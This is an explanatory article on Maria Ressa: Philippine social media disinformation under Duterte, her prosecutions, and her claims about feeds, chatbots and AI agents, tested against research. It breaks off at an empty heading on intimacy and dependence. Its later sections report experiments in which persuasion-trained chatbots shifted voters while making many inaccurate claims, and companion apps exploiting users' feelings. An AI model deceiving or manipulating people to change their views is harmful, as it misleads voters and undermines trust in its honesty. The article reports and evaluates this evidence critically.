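# Maria Ressa on AI, disinformation and the call for global AI red lines

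## Who is Maria Ressa, and what happened to her and Rappler?

Maria Ressa is a Filipino and American journalist, co-founder of the Philippine news site Rappler and joint winner of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She also campaigns for international limits on artificial intelligence, and in 2026 she became co-chair, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Much of what she argues about AI goes back to her experience with social media during Rodrigo Duterte's presidency, from 2016 to 2022. During that time, she and her newsroom investigated political manipulation on Facebook, became targets of it, and spent years in court.

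Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others. If they spread it without meaning to deceive, it is misinformation. An information operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe, often through fake accounts, paid posters and coordinated attacks. It can work without false statements. For example, a thousand fake accounts repeating an opinion mislead people about how many others hold it.

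Ressa ran CNN's Manila bureau until 1995 and then its Jakarta bureau, and became known for her reporting on terrorist networks. From 2004 to 2010 she headed news at the broadcaster ABS-CBN. She managed more than a thousand journalists there, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Maria Ressa on Digital Disinformation and Philippine Democracy in the Balance*. In 2012 she and three other women founded Rappler with a team of 12. About 100 people were at work there when a reporter visited in October 2017 for *What Happens When the Government Uses Facebook as a Weapon?* (2017).

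### A country on Facebook

Ressa told Nieman Lab that Rappler grew by 100 to 300 percent a year in its first few years, and she credited Facebook for part of that growth.

In 2016 Rappler reported that more than 96 percent of Filipino internet users were on Facebook. Most people in the Philippines have friends or relatives abroad, and they used Facebook to keep in touch. News, family talk and campaign material all arrived in the same feed. Facebook ordered that feed by engagement-based ranking, choosing what to show users by predicting what would hold their attention or draw a reaction. The ranking did not reward accuracy, and a popular page could compete with a newspaper. Mocha Uson, a singer and dancer who campaigned for Duterte, had more than 4 million followers and boasted in September 2016 that her page drew more engagement than the country's top media groups.

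Duterte's campaign understood this early. Its social media chief, Nic Gabunada, told Rappler that he had built a network with 10 million pesos (about $200,000) and up to 500 volunteers, each of whom handled 300 to 6,000 members. The centre set the daily message, and the volunteers' groups made their own posts. Gabunada insisted that these were real people, not bots (programs that post automatically). By his account the campaign was cheap and well run, but Rappler's reporters wanted to know what else was running alongside it.

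### The "Propaganda War" series

In October 2016 Rappler published a three-part investigation. The first part, *Propaganda war*, opened with an incident from the month before. After a bombing in Davao City, Duterte declared a state of lawlessness. On the same day an anonymous account began sharing a genuine but five-month-old Rappler story about a man arrested with a bomb at a Davao checkpoint. Pro-Duterte pages shared it as if it were new, which made the declaration look justified, and it stayed among Rappler's top ten stories for more than 48 hours.

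The series relies on an unnamed source for its claim that a team of three operators could earn 5 million pesos a month. The bot activity is better documented. More than 30,000 tweets mentioning Duterte appeared between midnight and 2 a.m. on one night in November 2015, at times over 700 a minute. Not all the manipulation favoured Duterte. When Rappler examined its own online election poll, it found that most of the fake votes had gone to a rival, Mar Roxas, and deleting them put Duterte in first place.

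Rappler investigated 26 Facebook accounts after an investment analyst sent it a list of accounts he found suspicious. *How investigating a set of Facebook accounts revealed a coordinated effort*, by Rappler researchers Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza, describes the investigation. The reporters entered each account's stated details in a spreadsheet and checked them. "Mutya Bautista", for instance, claimed to be a software analyst at ABS-CBN, but ABS-CBN said she did not work there. A reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture appears online, traced her profile photo to a South Korean pop singer. Filipinos tend to have many Facebook friends, but Bautista had only 17, though she belonged to more than a hundred groups. All 26 accounts had fewer than 50 friends. Two of them shared the same article on the same day with identical captions, including the punctuation. The reporters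 concluded that all 26 were sock puppets, invented identities that make a point of view look more popular than it is.

Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza then looked for whoever was behind the accounts. The accounts kept promoting the same few websites, several of which shared an advertising ID, a code that Google assigns to each advertising account. An old registration record for one site listed a man's name, which one of the 26 accounts also used. They call him only the "potential" puppet master, which seems appropriately cautious.

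Rappler wrote that the accounts extended to a network that "influences at least 3 million other accounts". The researchers probably reached this figure by adding up the members of the groups that each account had joined. Bautista's groups alone came to more than 2.3 million. Such a total measures a possible audience, but it can count the same person several times and includes people who never looked at the group, some of whom had joined only to buy and sell things. It cannot show how many people saw a given post, believed it or changed their vote. For comparison, Rappler found in September 2016 that Facebook users had shared content from one of the promoted websites 11,900 times. Shares are not views either, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the series used the word "influences" loosely.

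The 26 accounts mainly supported Ferdinand Marcos Jr., then a candidate for vice-president, by attacking his rivals and denying the abuses of his father's dictatorship. At least one of the websites they promoted also favoured Duterte. But the Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders*, an unsigned chapter based on Rappler's data, presents them as a sample of a network for electing and supporting Duterte. The chapter also reports that by November 2016 Rappler had documented more than 50,000 accounts under the network's "direct control", which is hard to reconcile with its counting sincere supporters among them.

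In October 2016 Rappler was more cautious about the state's role, writing that it was unclear whether the campaign's accounts were working with official channels. Stronger signs came later, when the government made Uson an assistant secretary for social media and gave work to another pro-Duterte blogger, RJ Nieto. In 2019 Facebook removed 67 pages, 68 accounts, 40 groups and 25 Instagram accounts because their operators had used fake accounts and coordinated with one another. *Nic Gabunada's amazing social media network* (Tordesillas, 2019) recounts how Facebook's investigators traced them to Gabunada. This is the best outside support for Rappler's general picture, since Facebook could see account data that reporters could not. It does not settle whether Gabunada's 2016 volunteers were what he said they were.

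Ressa says she warned Facebook before the series came out. By her account, she joked to the company's staff that Donald Trump could win the coming US election, everyone laughed, and after he won they asked her for the data again.

### The attacks on Ressa

The series drew an immediate reaction, and at one point Ressa recorded more than 90 hate messages an hour. The fullest study of what followed is *Maria Ressa: Fighting an Onslaught of Online Violence* (2021), which Julie Posetti, Diana Maynard and Kalina Bontcheva wrote for the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), a press organisation in Washington. They collected nearly 400,000 tweets directed at Ressa between December 2019 and February 2021, and about 57,000 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. They used software to find abusive language in this material, then sorted the results into attacks on her credibility as a journalist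 ("liar", "queen of fake news"), personal attacks, and attacks on her supposed political loyalties.

| Sample | Items | Credibility | Personal | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments on Ressa's Facebook page | 9,433 | 25% | 14% | 15% |
| Highly explicit abuse on her page | 263 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Highly explicit abuse elsewhere on Facebook | 1,387 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Highly explicit abuse on Twitter | 1,128 | 56% | 44% | no separate category |

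The first row gives shares of all comments, and the other rows give shares of the abuse alone. Only 4 percent of the comments on her page supported her, so there were about 14 attacks for each supportive comment. Across the combined data, the researchers classed 14 percent of the abuse as misogynistic, sexist or sexually explicit. Some of it called for her rape or murder. The largest surge in abuse on her page came in October 2016, the month of the series, and the largest on Twitter came in May 2020, after she misspoke in a television interview.

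Posetti and her colleagues acknowledge that their software worked mainly on English, or English mixed with Tagalog, caught only about half of the abusive English messages, and handled threats inside images badly. The study also leaves out Facebook Messenger, where Ressa says the worst messages arrived. The totals are therefore too low. The percentages also need care because the 1,128 explicit tweets, about 0.3 percent of the tweets collected, show what the worst abuse consisted of, not how much of the talk about Ressa was abusive. Rappler was a partner in the research and supplied much of the Facebook data from Sharktank, the monitoring database it built after the 2016 investigation.

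The analytics firm Graphika examined 196,000 tweets from the nine days around Ressa's conviction in June 2020. The dominant group expressed shock and support. Just under 600 pro-Duterte accounts produced a little over 2,400 of the tweets, or roughly 1 percent. Many of these accounts were new, about a quarter had ten followers or fewer, and the newest were the most active. ICFJ calls these "possible indicators" that the accounts were created in bulk. It concludes that some of the attacks were coordinated, which the data can support.

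The study's boldest conclusion is that online violence created the conditions for Ressa's prosecution. Nieto promoted the hashtag #ArrestMariaRessa in May 2017 while travelling with Duterte on a state visit to Russia, and police arrested Ressa less than two years later. But the causal claim rests on this timing and on interviews with Ressa's lawyer and colleagues, and officials who wanted to prosecute her may not have needed encouragement from posts on Facebook. The physical danger is easier to establish, because after someone published Ressa's office address in 2019, Duterte supporters got past the building's security and held up their slogans against the newsroom's glass walls.

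### The court cases

The most serious case began with an article unrelated to Duterte. In May 2012, the Rappler writer Reynaldo Santos Jr. reported that the country's chief justice had used vehicles belonging to businessmen, among them Wilfredo Keng. The article cited an intelligence report that it said linked Keng to human trafficking and drug smuggling. That September, President Benigno Aquino III signed a cybercrime law that made online libel a separate crime. The Supreme Court suspended the law within days after it took effect, then upheld it on 18 February 2014. The next day, Rappler corrected the spelling of "evasion" in the 2012 article.

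Keng complained to the National Bureau of Investigation in 2017. The bureau rejected the complaint in February 2018 but reversed itself in March. The 2012 article appeared before the cybercrime law existed, so to prosecute, the Department of Justice treated the spelling correction as a new publication. The time limit for ordinary libel is one year, and Keng had complained more than three years after the correction. The cybercrime law set no limit of its own, so the department applied an older statute and arrived at twelve years. The Court of Appeals later put the limit at fifteen.

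Officers arrested Ressa on the evening of 13 February 2019 and held her overnight. On 15 June 2020 a Manila court convicted her and Santos and sentenced them to between six months and six years in prison, but allowed them bail while they appealed. Judge Rainelda Estacio-Montesa found that Rappler had offered no proof that it checked the accusations against Keng, and that it had published them in "reckless disregard" of whether they were true. She also held it against the defendants that neither had testified.

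Duterte's office denied any part in the case and pointed out that a private citizen had brought the complaint. The National Press Club, a Philippine journalists' group that critics accuse of being close to Duterte, also said the arrest was not harassment. But the state chose to prosecute, on a theory its own investigators had first declined to pursue. Ressa and Rappler also faced many other cases. In July 2017 Duterte told the nation that Americans fully owned Rappler, which would break the constitutional ban on foreign ownership of media. The corporate regulator opened an inquiry the next month and revoked Rappler's licence in January 2018. Tax charges followed over a 2015 investment by the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investor. By March 2021, by ICFJ's count, Ressa was fighting nine cases at once. None of this proves that Duterte gave an order, but the UN's human rights chief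 saw a "pattern of intimidation", and the number of cases makes coincidence hard to believe.

Ramona Diaz's documentary *A Thousand Cuts* (2020) follows Ressa through these years. In October 2021 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to Ressa and the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov for their efforts to protect freedom of expression.

Courts have since ruled in her favour in most of the other cases. The Court of Tax Appeals acquitted her and Rappler of four tax charges in January 2023, and another court cleared her of a fifth that September. In June 2025 a court in Pasig acquitted her and five other Rappler executives of breaking the foreign ownership rules. The Court of Appeals had meanwhile sent the licence case back to the regulator, and Rappler kept publishing.

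The libel conviction still stands. The Court of Appeals upheld it, raised the possible prison term and in October 2022 refused to reconsider. Ressa took the case to the Supreme Court, which in January 2024 agreed to hear from Irene Khan, the UN's expert on freedom of expression. There was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026. The court has recently shown some unease about the law in another case. In November 2026 it acquitted a woman who had criticised a mayor, and held that prosecutors must prove actual malice when a statement concerns a public officer's official conduct, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SC clears woman of cyber libel over Facebook posts about Quezon mayor* (2026). Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false, or not caring whether it is. The ruling may not help Ressa much, because Keng is a businessman and the trial judge has already found reckless disregard.

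Duterte is now on trial at the International Criminal Court, charged with crimes against humanity over killings between 2011 and 2019, many of them in his "war on drugs". He denies the charges, according to Cole's *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies* (2026). Ressa testified from 1 to 3 December 2026, the first of about 100 witnesses prosecutors expect to call, according to CNA's *'The horror': Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa gives evidence* (2026). She described how her reporters had tracked the killings and, according to Geronimo's *Maria Ressa* (2026), the propaganda machinery that built public support for Duterte's government. *Ressa's testimony proves a culture of impunity during Duterte presidency* (Umil, 2026) reports that by the third day she was describing how social media was used against Duterte's critics and the families of the dead.

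## How does Ressa say social media damages democracy, and is she right?

Ressa argues that social media companies damage democracy through the way they make money. They sell advertising, so they earn more the longer people stay. Their ranking algorithms therefore favour posts that provoke a reaction, and posts that stir anger or fear reliably do. Lies then spread faster than facts, presumably because people who invent a story can make it as enraging as they like. People who no longer agree on facts stop trusting each other and their institutions, and elections stop being fair because voters base their choices on falsehoods. As Ressa said in her *Nobel Lecture* (2021), "without facts, you can't have truth. Without truth, you can't have trust." There is reasonable evidence for her claims about ranking, but much less for her claims about whole democracies.

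### From terrorist networks to Facebook

Part of this argument is older than Ressa's quarrel with Facebook. Her book *From Bin Laden to Facebook* (2013) came out of her reporting on terrorism and the 2008 kidnapping of an ABS-CBN news team in the southern Philippines. In it she traced how extremist ideas spread between friends and relatives, much like an infection. She had just built Rappler around social media and was still hopeful about it, since good causes could spread the same way.

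In her Nobel lecture, Ressa blames the social media companies themselves. She borrows the term "surveillance capitalism" from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff to describe a business that records what people do, uses the records to predict their behaviour, and sells the chance to influence it. In *Remarks by Maria Ressa* (2023), a talk she gave to international lawyers in April 2022, she said that arguments over which posts to delete come too late, because the harm starts when companies collect personal data and decide what to amplify. For that reason, she denies that the problem is a free speech issue.

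*How to Stand Up to a Dictator* (2022) makes the same case through the story of her life. She told the lawyers that its prologue would begin with Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, when she first saw people's realities "splintering". In an October 2023 PBS interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, she called social media humanity's first contact with AI, because machine learning builds a model of each user that advertisers pay to exploit.

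The two books suggest different causes. If falsehoods pass from person to person like a cold, they should spread widely even in a feed that no algorithm has ranked.

### Do lies spread faster?

Ressa's main evidence is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), a study of Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The researchers took stories that six fact-checking organisations had rated. They traced about 126,000 cascades, or chains of retweets from a single original tweet, involving some 3 million people. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. The most successful 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

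Fact-checkers may pick unusual rumours, so the researchers also had three students check thousands of cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly identical.

The "six times faster" that Ressa quoted to PBS is therefore a real result, for one audience size on one platform. But the study does not support her frequent claim that lies "laced with anger and hate" spread faster. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, but the researchers report no such difference for anger. They also did not attribute the gap to an algorithm. Vosoughi and his colleagues still found it after removing bots from the data, and concluded that people caused it, perhaps because false stories were more novel. Twitter only introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). Most of the years in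 the data come before that, which fits Ressa's 2013 idea of contagion better than her later charge against the companies.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Vosoughi and his colleagues had reported that false news also spread more deeply (through longer chains) and more broadly. But a story that reaches many people has to spread deeply, broadly or both, as Ugander points out in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*. So he and Juul compared true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. They concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms but false news is more infectious. This only partly corrects Ressa, since the false cascades were still bigger.

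Results from other places vary. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that in Chile, false content on Twitter engaged 3,000 users in two hours, while true content took six. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* found that users of a Taiwanese forum reposted true and false threads about vaccines equally often on average. The result that counts most against an argument about Facebook comes from an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on that site, in which true rumours got more shares each than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues mention this study but give it little weight because it was smaller than theirs and missed the growth of false news after 2013.

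### What does ranking do to people?

The evidence better supports Ressa's claim that ranking favours anger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's tweets scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for anger, a moderate difference, and 0.24 higher for hostility towards political opponents. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers valued the political tweets the algorithm chose less than those in the chronological feed, so Twitter cannot easily claim that it was giving them what they wanted.

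Whether this changes anyone's politics is harder to establish. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). During the 2020 US election they moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. They also saw more untrustworthy content, not less, which is the opposite of what Ressa's argument would predict. Other experiments in the same project cut reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, and did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

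Gauthier and colleagues offer a reason for the null result. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who gave up the algorithm barely changed, as in the Meta study. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, and people keep following such accounts after they switch it off. If that is right, an experiment that turns off the algorithm for people who have used it for years can't measure the effect it has already had.

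The results call for caution because only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may differ from other users. The algorithm also had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. But posts from news outlets appeared 58 percent less often in the algorithmic feed, which is good evidence for Ressa's complaint that platforms are "biased against journalists", at least for X in 2023.

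Partisan hostility can change when researchers directly alter how many hostile posts people see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day trial with 1,256 American users of X. A browser extension moved hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer such posts warmed by 2.1 degrees and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. Those shifts are small, though the researchers estimate that they equal about three years of change in American society. They also found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which is evidence against the idea that anger keeps people on the site.

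All these experiments took place in the United States. The effects may be larger in a country where most people reach the internet through Facebook, but that is a guess.

### The 72 percent figure

Ressa cites V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, to show that democracy is failing. She told Bennett and Cuevas that the share of the world under authoritarian rule had risen from 60 to 72 percent in a year. V-Dem did report 72 percent for 2022, but its figure for 2021 was 70 percent.

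Even the correct figure is weak evidence about the effect of platforms. It counts people, so large countries dominate it. China accounts for about a quarter of the 72 percent, but the Communist Party has ruled there since 1949 and blocked Facebook in 2009. India accounts for another quarter or so, because V-Dem now classes it as an "electoral autocracy". Social media may have played some part there, but so did a dominant party and its pressure on courts and the press. To show that platforms were the cause, a researcher would have to compare similar countries, or the same country before and after people took up social media, and rule out other explanations.

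Ressa made a more direct claim at Duterte's trial, where she testified that online attacks had led to physical harm. According to Umil, she cited 15 killings of members of Karapatan, a human rights group that a government task force had attacked, and the deaths of 23 journalists and 66 lawyers under Duterte. We can't tell from these totals which victims had faced online attacks first, or whether the attacks contributed to their deaths. When Duterte's lawyer asked what marked a killing as part of the drug war, Ressa pointed to Duterte's policy and orders, as Apacible reports in *Ressa* (2026). Her answer makes Duterte the main cause of the killings, with social media at most contributing to them.

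### Cambridge Analytica

At the same trial, Ressa said that Cambridge Analytica had used the Philippines as "a testing ground for tactics of mass manipulation" (Cuda, 2026, *Duterte Trial*). Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz. Facebook estimated that about 1.2 million of them were in the Philippines, more than in any other country except the United States. The consultancy's parent company advertised that it had recast an unnamed Philippine politician as a tough man of action. A 2015 photograph shows Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, with men who later worked for Duterte's campaign. Duterte's side denied hiring the consultancy.

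The "testing ground" idea comes from Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. He told Ressa in 2019 that the company tried out methods in countries like the Philippines, where it was less likely to get caught, before using them in the West. But Wylie left in 2014, two years before Duterte's election, and it is an inference that the company worked for Duterte or that its methods won him votes. Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the company's techniques were mostly standard and that some of its staff had doubted them. The volunteer network that Nic Gabunada described would not have needed stolen data.

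### The 2022 election

In May 2022 Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the late dictator's son, won the presidency with almost 59 percent of the vote, more than twice the share of his main rival, Leni Robredo. A month earlier Ressa had told the lawyers that "part of the reason" for his lead was a long-running information operation. She said Rappler had documented online material from as early as 2014 that rewrote the history of the dictatorship.

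There is good evidence that such campaigns existed. Rappler published an investigation of the Marcos network in 2019. In September 2020, Facebook removed fake accounts run from China. Ressa told her Oslo audience that these accounts had polished the Marcoses' image, promoted Duterte's daughter Sara and attacked Ressa herself. Tsek.ph, a Philippine fact-checking coalition, found during the election campaign that false claims mostly helped Marcos and hurt Robredo.

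This doesn't show how many votes the false claims moved. Marcos had other advantages. Sara Duterte ran alongside him, which combined his family's support in the north with her father's in the south. The Marcoses had been winning elections again since the 1990s, and many voters felt that the governments after 1986 had let them down. Ressa doubted the polls that showed him far ahead, but the last major ones put him at 56 percent, close to the result. It seems fair to call the false claims "part of the reason" he won. A stronger claim would need evidence about voters, which would be hard to collect for propaganda that worked slowly over eight years.

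Ressa tried to counter it. Before the vote, Rappler and 15 other news organisations shared fact-checks, civic and church groups spread them, researchers reported each week on how people were being misled, and lawyers filed cases. The government's top lawyer asked the Supreme Court to stop Rappler's part in this, calling fact-checking prior restraint, or censorship before publication. The project did not prevent a landslide, though nobody can say what would have happened without it.

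### Paid marketers and real grievances

For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed 20 people who produced disinformation in the Philippines and observed their fake accounts. Advertising and public relations strategists with respectable day jobs were at the top of the trade, and took on political clients as side work. Below them were anonymous influencers with large followings, and then poorly paid operators of fake accounts. People in the trade worked for politicians of various parties. On this account, improving how Facebook ranks posts would not reduce the demand for disinformation, and the strategists would take their skills to another platform.

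The media scholar Cherian George, who responded to a lecture Ressa gave days before she received the Nobel prize, broadly agrees with her. But he too pointed to Ong's work, and complained that the world worries about foreign interference while neglecting marketing firms and states that deceive their own people.

Other scholars doubt that deception explains Duterte's support at all. The sociologist Nicole Curato spent time in poor communities recovering from a typhoon, and argued in 2016 that people there supported him because they feared crime and drugs, felt ignored by earlier governments, and hoped he would act. This seriously challenges Ressa's argument, because correcting false posts would not remove those fears. But she could still be right, since propaganda often works on fears that people already have.

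Ressa already allows for the role of the hired strategists. She told the lawyers in 2022 that online operations give politicians "plausible deniability", because someone else does the dirty work. She also does not think the outcome is fixed. In the same talk, she said that inspiration spreads as fast as anger, and credited Ukraine's president with putting social media to good use. She is less convincing about the scale of the damage. When Bennett suggested on PBS that her phrase "tech-enabled Armageddon" might strike people as hyperbole, she cited her own arrests and the 2018 study. Her arrests show what can happen to a journalist, but not how far social media has weakened democracy elsewhere.

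### Facebook's partner and critic

Ressa made many of these accusations while her newsroom worked for Facebook. In April 2018 the company made Rappler and another Philippine outlet, Vera Files, its fact-checking partners. Facebook pays its partners to check posts, and it adds a warning to those they rate false and shows them to fewer people. Duterte's office complained that both outlets were biased. Google also helped Rappler build its own new platform, as Ressa acknowledged in Oslo. It is hard to find signs that Ressa went easy on the companies, though the money could have given her a reason to.

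In September 2020 Ressa joined the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics that the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr helped to start. Zuboff was also a member. The group had no authority over Facebook, which was setting up an official Oversight Board to review its content decisions. The critics thought the official board was too slow and too narrow, and used their group to put public pressure on Facebook before the US election.

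The companies have since cut back on moderation. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he dismissed many of the people who dealt with abuse and false content. In January 2025 Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on user-written notes instead. Ressa warned of dangerous times ahead for journalism and democracy, and rejected Mark Zuckerberg's claim to be defending free speech. By her own reasoning, though, fact-checking is downstream work, and losing it should matter less than how the company ranks posts. Meta's announcement did not cover the Philippines, so it did not end Rappler's partnership, but it showed how easily the company could end it.

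## What does Ressa say AI is doing to people, and what does the evidence show?

Ressa thinks chatbots and AI agents extend the damage that social media feeds began. By her account, feeds captured people's attention, chatbots now exploit their wish for closeness, and agents will take over their choices. Experiments support part of this, showing that chatbots can change political opinions and that some companion apps play on their users' feelings. Her warnings about elections have held up less well, and the case against agents is still mostly a forecast.

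### From "first contact" to three waves

In 2023 Ressa began calling social media humanity's first contact with AI and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) the second. The comparison comes from *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (March 2023), an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group. In *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, Carrigan (2023) describes the second contact as a move from machine curation to machine creation. A feed selects from what people have made, while a chatbot makes the content itself. Carrigan also complains that Harris discusses the race between AI companies without the economics behind it. Ressa does discuss the economics, blaming the companies' business model.

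Harris and Ressa both spoke at the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington in May 2023. Rappler reported that Ressa said technology was advancing exponentially while the response still moved "at glacial speed". A few days later, in an interview for Dancel's *Releasing AI into the wild 'like open-sourcing the Manhattan Project'* (2023), she said that the first kind of AI had weaponised fear, anger and hate, and that chatbots would lead to "weaponising intimacy".

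Ressa broadened her criticism in speeches over the next two years. The Rooney Center (2024) advertised her March 2024 lecture at Notre Dame as a warning about AI-powered surveillance, persuasion and control, and a discussion of whether developers could build AI that respects truth and dissent. In her commencement address at Harvard that May, she told graduates that if they did not fight for democracy now, there would be little left for them to lead. In *Hope Comes from Action* (2025), delivered at the Vatican in January 2025, she compared the present to the period 80 years earlier when new technology had helped fascism rise. Two weeks later she spoke in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but there is little written record of that talk.

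She set out the three waves in a Reuters interview in September 2026, which appeared in Portuguese as Folha de S.Paulo's *Ganhadora do Nobel da Paz pede regulação da IA* (2026). In the first wave, she said, social media platforms captured attention, which polarised societies and isolated individuals. In the second, chatbots "hack" human biology through intimacy, by talking like a friend and getting the response a friend would get. The third wave is AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, alone or together. It takes away agency, the ability to make one's own choices. She said these machines no longer just pretend to be human but act on people's behalf.

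The stages are less distinct than this suggests. In a speech text that RECOWA News published, apparently from the Vatican address, Ressa says social media "hacked our biology" and already asks whether people still have individual agency. Calling everything AI can also mislead. Ranking systems and chatbots both rely on machine learning, but evidence that a feed makes people angrier does not show that a chatbot will make them dependent.

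Ressa's latest book, *The Fight Back* (2026), turns the idea of agency into advice for citizens, with ten goals and a hundred actions. It also describes a crisis of accountability, in which powerful people answer to no one. In an interview for Myska's *We Face a 'Tech Coup' and an 'Information Armageddon'* (2026), she called the growing merger of technology companies and state power "the authoritarian stack" and accused Big Tech of cloning people for profit.

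### What Harari says, and what Ressa says

Ressa and Harari appeared together in London on 5 October 2026, before an audience of about 900. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) is an edited extract of their conversation, in which Harari made the stronger claims. He said that AI is an agent rather than a tool because it can make decisions by itself, and that a less intelligent being has never controlled a more intelligent one. He wanted companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but he did not want to stop AI development.

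Ressa asked the questions for much of the extract. She mentioned that some whistleblowers doubt anyone can control the models, and asked Harari to comment. When the event's host, Carole Cadwalladr, asked Ressa about her own experience, Ressa talked about 2016 and the attacks meant to silence her.

Harari's rule about intelligence has exceptions. Elected politicians control scientists who are cleverer than they are, through budgets, laws and the power to dismiss people. His example of chickens and humans doesn't show whether such methods would work on a superintelligence. Ressa's position doesn't depend on his. She told Reuters that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", a phrase the scholar Kate Crawford had used before her, and this is hard to reconcile with a warning about superintelligence. She also said that people will lose control unless they act now, but that could happen even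 with quite stupid machines if enough people handed decisions over to them.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

About half the world's population lived in countries that held elections in 2024, and Ressa said the year would show whether democracy lived or died. She had already warned in Dancel's interview that chatbots released without guardrails would spread lies faster, more broadly and more intimately. Many others feared a flood of deepfakes, which are AI-made images, sound or video of things that never happened.

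The expected flood of AI fakes did not arrive in the 2024 elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 that went viral during the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections together. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major votes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as candidates using AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

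These counts miss fakes that nobody reported and those that circulated in private messages, and Meta had an interest in a low number. Some fakes were serious. In January 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. In April a fake recording portrayed President Marcos ordering the Philippine military to act against a foreign country. A fake video also showed Ressa promoting Bitcoin. But nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election that year, and on that point the alarm was exaggerated. The counts are much less useful for judging Ressa's other worry, that chatbots can persuade people in private conversations, because those conversations produce no viral videos to count.

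### Can a chatbot change someone's politics?

AI can persuade voters, at least when they agree to talk to it. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 election. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. These effects are large for a single conversation and bigger than political advertisements usually achieve.

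*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. They involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations with a model changed opinions more than a written message from the same model. The most effective method was to have the model fill its replies with factual claims. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on average, but around 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

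This is good evidence for one of Ressa's fears, that training a model to persuade can make it less truthful, much as ranking for engagement can favour bad content. But it is poor evidence that chatbots persuade through intimacy. When Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models personal information about the people they were talking to, persuasion rose by less than one point. People seem to change their minds because a chatbot gives them a lot of reasons, some of them false.

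The same ability can also help people. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

All these participants were paid and knew they were talking to an AI. Outside an experiment, a campaign would first have to get voters who dislike its candidate to sit through the conversation. That would be less of an obstacle if people were already asking a chatbot about politics and its owner had made it favor one side. The models in these studies are also well behind those of late 2026, so newer ones may be more persuasive.

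### Intimacy and dependence

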